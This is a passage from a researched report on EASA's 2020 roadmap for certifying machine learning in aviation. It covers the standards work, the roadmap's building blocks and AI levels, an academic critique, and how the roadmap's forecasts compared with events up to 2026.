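Even with guidance from EASA, applicants would need an agreed method of meeting it, like the one ED-12C provides for ordinary software. "ED" stands for EUROCAE Document, and EUROCAE is a non-profit organisation in which experts from manufacturers, service providers and regulators write aviation standards. EUROCAE's *Annual Report May 2018* (2019), which covers the year to April 2019, mentions preparations for a working group on AI. Pascal Medal of EASA sat on the EUROCAE Council, which approves new working groups, so the agency very probably knew of the plan and may have had a say in it.

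EUROCAE's *New working group* (2019) announced the creation of WG-114 on 19 June. The group's first task was to set out, within six months, the concerns that AI raised about current industry standards. It would then publish technical reports on selecting, implementing and certifying AI for aircraft and ground systems. The notice described AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", an idea that van Dijk called a misconception.

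WG-114 works jointly with G-34, a committee of the American standards organisation SAE International. The Daedalean project ran in parallel with their work, and its report compared the various efforts to set standards. The joint standard took much longer than the project and was still in preparation when EASA issued the second edition of its guidance. The agency planned to fill in its own accepted methods as the standard progressed.

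## The first roadmap and how its forecasts held up

The task force's mandate required the roadmap to cover three subjects: opportunities and challenges, effects on the agency, and courses of action. The 30-page roadmap that EASA published in February 2020 covers them unevenly.

EASA gave the most space in the roadmap to opportunities and challenges, covering seven areas of aviation from aircraft design to the environment. For example, it cited university research estimating that predictive maintenance (replacing parts before they fail) could increase aircraft availability by up to 35 per cent.

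EASA said less about how AI would affect its own work. It thought the rules for aircraft design could already accommodate machine learning, while those for operations, maintenance, air traffic management and aerodromes would need changes for particular uses, such as flights with a smaller crew. It also expected AI to affect all its core processes, including certification, but gave little detail on how it would adapt them.

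The roadmap set out five objectives and a table of 19 actions running to 2025 and beyond. Many of the actions, such as taking part in research, would be hard to fail. The main exceptions were the promises of guidance for each class of AI application, because EASA set dates for them.

### The focus on machine learning

EASA defined AI as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human", but the roadmap dealt mainly with machine learning because traditional methods could not assess it. In symbolic AI, such as an expert system, programmers still write the rules by hand.

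Leaving out symbolic AI was a sensible use of a small group's time, but EASA brought it back into scope in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), partly because some applicants had turned to it. EASA had prioritised machine learning because it was hard to make it meet aviation's high safety standards, and the same difficulty had led these applicants to look for alternatives.

### The four building blocks

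The European Commission's expert group published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019: oversight; transparency; accountability; technical robustness and safety; fairness and non-discrimination; privacy and sound data handling; and societal and environmental well-being. EASA used all seven as the content of its first building block, the trustworthiness analysis. Applicants would have to answer questions about each requirement before EASA evaluated the application. Engineers could develop methods for technical robustness and safety but not for societal and environmental well-being, so EASA planned to write separate guidance on well-being.

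Learning assurance, the second block, was meant to give enough confidence that a machine-learning application does what its developers intend. It would not replace development assurance altogether. For a runway finder, engineers would still use the traditional method at the top, to set out what the system must do, and at the bottom, for the hardware and core software that run the network. Learning assurance would fill the gap between them, where nobody can write low-level requirements. The evidence there would concern the images and the training:

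- whether the images are correct and complete for the function, and free of harmful bias;
- whether the test images have the same mix of conditions as the training images;
- how the engineers chose the network's design and settings;
- how accurate the network is, and where its limits lie.

EASA also wanted learning assurance to deal with later changes, such as retraining part of a network or reusing one built for another task. The roadmap listed these only as headings. The Daedalean report, which EASA called a first major step in defining learning assurance, supplied the W-shaped process a month later.

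Explainability, the third block, means giving people an understandable account of how an application reached its result. EASA's example was a network that distinguished wolves from dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background. An engineer could find this mistake by examining which features the network's deeper layers had detected, but testing it on more pictures of wolves in snow would not have exposed it. EASA left open how to do the same for applications that make decisions instead of recognising images.

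The fourth block, safety risk mitigation, covered cases where nobody can explain a network well enough. A human could stay in command, or a monitor could watch the network's output and switch to a traditional backup. Engineers could also surround the network with fixed rules or have a second, independent AI check it. A more distant idea was to "license" an AI, presumably much as an authority licenses a pilot. EASA took this idea partly from the 2015 NASA study by Bhattacharyya and Cofer.

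Every application would need the trustworthiness analysis. EASA would adjust the weight of the other three blocks according to the type of application, how much harm a failure could do, and how strong the mitigation was. An applicant with a good backup system might therefore need less learning assurance, but EASA did not work out how much less.

### Three levels and one policy

EASA derived its three levels from the expert group's requirement for oversight. At Level 1 the machine assists a person, for instance by picking out the most critical of the many notices pilots must read before a flight. At Level 2 either the person or the machine performs a function while the other monitors. At Level 3 the machine works without human intervention during the operation, though people still design and oversee it.

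The AI levels describe the human's part in the work, unlike the software levels A to E, which describe the harm a failure could do. A system that advises a pilot where to divert is Level 1, even though bad advice could be dangerous. EASA clarified the distinction in 2023 by stating that both the AI level and the criticality of the application would determine how much guidance applied.

EASA also decided to write one policy for every aviation domain "rather than issuing domain-specific guidance". The case for this is that incomplete training data causes much the same problem in a cockpit as in a control tower. By 2023 the agency had found that the domains shared most but not all of the problems, and it proposed common rules with additions for each domain.

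### What the roadmap left unsettled

Systems that keep learning in service were the hardest case. If a network that detects runways adjusted its weights after every landing, it would soon differ from the version EASA had examined and from those on other aircraft of the same type. EASA called such learning "incompatible with current certification processes" and postponed the problem. It repeated this in 2023 and added that such learning would need to be strongly limited in safety-related systems.

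Several narrower questions also remained. Aviation had no agreed measures of a network's accuracy or error rate. Recurrent networks, which feed some of their results back into later calculations, might need separate guidance. EASA also left the meaning of "human in the loop" for further discussion, because organisations used the phrase differently.

### The critique by Emanuilov and Dheu

Two doctoral researchers in law at the University of Leuven published a detailed critique, *Flying High for AI?*, the following year (Emanuilov and Dheu, 2021). They called the roadmap "a good start" but thought many of its central ideas were too vague.

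Emanuilov and Dheu criticised the definition of AI, among other things. They argued that it did not separate AI from ordinary automation, which can also appear to emulate a person in simple, repetitive tasks. They also argued that imitating people was an odd test, because human performance is often the weakness that AI is supposed to remedy. They disliked phrases such as "coming to its own conclusions", which suggested that software meant to support decisions had a will of its own. EASA moved close to what they had wanted in 2023, when it adopted a definition from the draft EU AI Act in which technology produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

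They argued that people place trust in the institutions that approve a system, and that trustworthiness is not a property of the software. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, had led people to question the FAA's approval process. They also thought EASA had neglected trust between companies that rely on each other's AI. Later evidence supports their concern about trust within the industry. About two-thirds of the aviation professionals who answered an EASA survey rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's September 2025 report *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

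They objected to making ethics a certification requirement because "fairness" means different things in different cases. An engine maker's model might improve safety performance for one airline but not for another with a less profitable data-sharing agreement. An airline might assign crews by predicted fatigue, with some crews ending up on the unprofitable short routes. Neither case has a purely technical answer. They accepted that an EU agency had to follow the expert group's guidelines, but wanted EASA to work out what the guidelines' terms meant in aviation.

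Perhaps their strongest safety argument concerned the "automation paradox", in which people rely too heavily on a capable machine and misjudge its limits. They said it contributed to the loss of Air France flight 447. EASA had said little about this, although at Levels 1 and 2 it relied on people to catch the machine's mistakes. In 2023, EASA made human factors a separate building block. EASA (2026) warned in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

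Emanuilov and Dheu also found gaps in particular fields. Engine makers increasingly sell flight hours instead of engines, which blurs the line between a product and a service. In air traffic management, AI could create responsibilities that existing law does not cover. Accidents are so rare that an algorithm may have too few examples to learn what precedes them. An attack on AI can exploit a well-known limitation of the algorithm, so the attacker may not need advanced cybersecurity knowledge. More generally, they wanted EASA to certify an AI application as one part of a network of connected systems.

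Their main practical proposal was a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches and learns. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had recently begun something similar. EASA's partnership contracts already let its experts learn from companies, but the contracts were for studying concepts, not for trials under relaxed rules.

They also accused EASA of overlooking AI as a tool for regulators. This criticism is only partly fair, since EASA had discussed using AI to analyse safety data. They made a better point about certification, which was that software could track how an approved system performs over time, so the regulator would not have to wait for an accident before reassessing it. In 2023 EASA listed assessing applicants' data as a possible use of AI.

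The authors warned that AI would have to work safely alongside automation that aviation had spent more than 80 years standardising, and that the industry might have to reopen settled standards. They also asked who would be liable if software from several companies contributed to an accident. They conceded that liability lay outside EASA's remit, but thought the roadmap should raise the question. EASA had raised it only in a single sentence of the introduction.

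In his foreword, Patrick Ky had described the roadmap as an initial proposal and a starting point for discussion. That reasonably answers the complaints about sandboxes and liability, which EASA could take up later. It answers the complaints about definitions less well because, as Emanuilov and Dheu pointed out, vague terms could undermine the discussion EASA wanted.

### Forecasts and events

| Forecast in 2020 | Expected | What happened |
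|---|---|---|
| Updated roadmap | every year | one update, in May 2023 |
| First guidance for Level 1 | 2021 | December 2021 |
| First guidance for Level 2 | 2022 | draft in February 2023, published in March 2024 |
| First guidance for Level 3 | 2024 | draft in June 2026 |
| First approvals | 2025 | no report of one found |
| Final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | first rules proposed in November 2025, still under review in September 2026 |

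EASA kept to its timetable for Level 1. It released a draft for comment in April 2021 (AIN, 2021) and published the guidance that December. The later deadlines slipped. EASA (2026) took comments on its draft Level 3 guidance until 12 August 2026, about two years after the guidance was due.

In 2023 EASA explained that it had based its first timetable on forecasts from the main companies in large commercial aviation, and that an "aggressive" schedule had helped it produce guidance early. By then those companies had become much more cautious in their long-term forecasts, moving single-pilot airliners from 2030 to about 2035 and autonomous airliners from 2035 to 2050 or later. The forecast for the first approvals stayed at 2025, and EASA thought they might come sooner.

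### Has EASA approved a machine-learning system?

In October 2024, the agency still considered 2025 possible. Guillaume Soudain, by then its AI programme manager, told a conference that month that the framework allowed certification of a Level 1 system in 2025, according to *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024). In an undated article, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named two likely candidates for the following 12 months: a runway overrun alerting system, which warns pilots that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, and traffic detection.

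A system of the first kind won European certification in 2026 for Embraer's E-Jet E2 family, as reported in Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). But nothing found so far shows that Embraer's system uses machine learning, which an overrun warning does not require. EASA certified an Airbus system with a similar purpose on the A330 in 2015, four years before it received what it counted as its first AI applications. Emanuilov and Dheu call the Airbus system an early example of AI, so the answer to the question depends partly on how AI is defined.

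Another lead is an undated set of slides from Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA). *AI Regulation* mentions a supplemental type certificate (an approval of a change to an existing aircraft design) for installing Daedalean's landing guidance. FOCA did not indicate whether Daedalean had obtained the certificate or only applied for it.

Evidence from September 2026 suggests that EASA had not yet given its first approval. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA described AI for pilots and controllers as "already being explored" and named no approved system. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on demonstrations at EASA's conference in Cologne that month, including software that helps a crew compare its options, but also mentioned no approval. EASA keeps applications confidential, so it could have approved a minor function without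 attracting notice, but it had forecast the first approval for years and would have had good reason to announce it.

### The rules under preparation

EASA can approve a product before new rules exist. By 2023 it was applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features the existing rules do not cover. General rules would give all applicants the same starting point.

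EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and 2 systems, but only those that learn from data. EASA wrote it partly in response to the EU AI Act, so draft rules now cover the ethical questions that entered the roadmap through voluntary guidelines. Bailey reported a three-month consultation in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, but according to Ryan it closed only in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments.

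EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. It had not published this proposal by September. The first two proposals of the year listed in its consultation tool dealt with aerodromes and environmental standards.

The law behind the first proposal was also changing. Nine days after EASA published it, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to both the AI Act and EASA's Basic Regulation. The Council gave final approval to simplified AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). EASA may therefore have to revise its draft to fit the amended law as well as the public comments, so the roadmap's forecast of final guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in 2026 looks very unlikely to hold.
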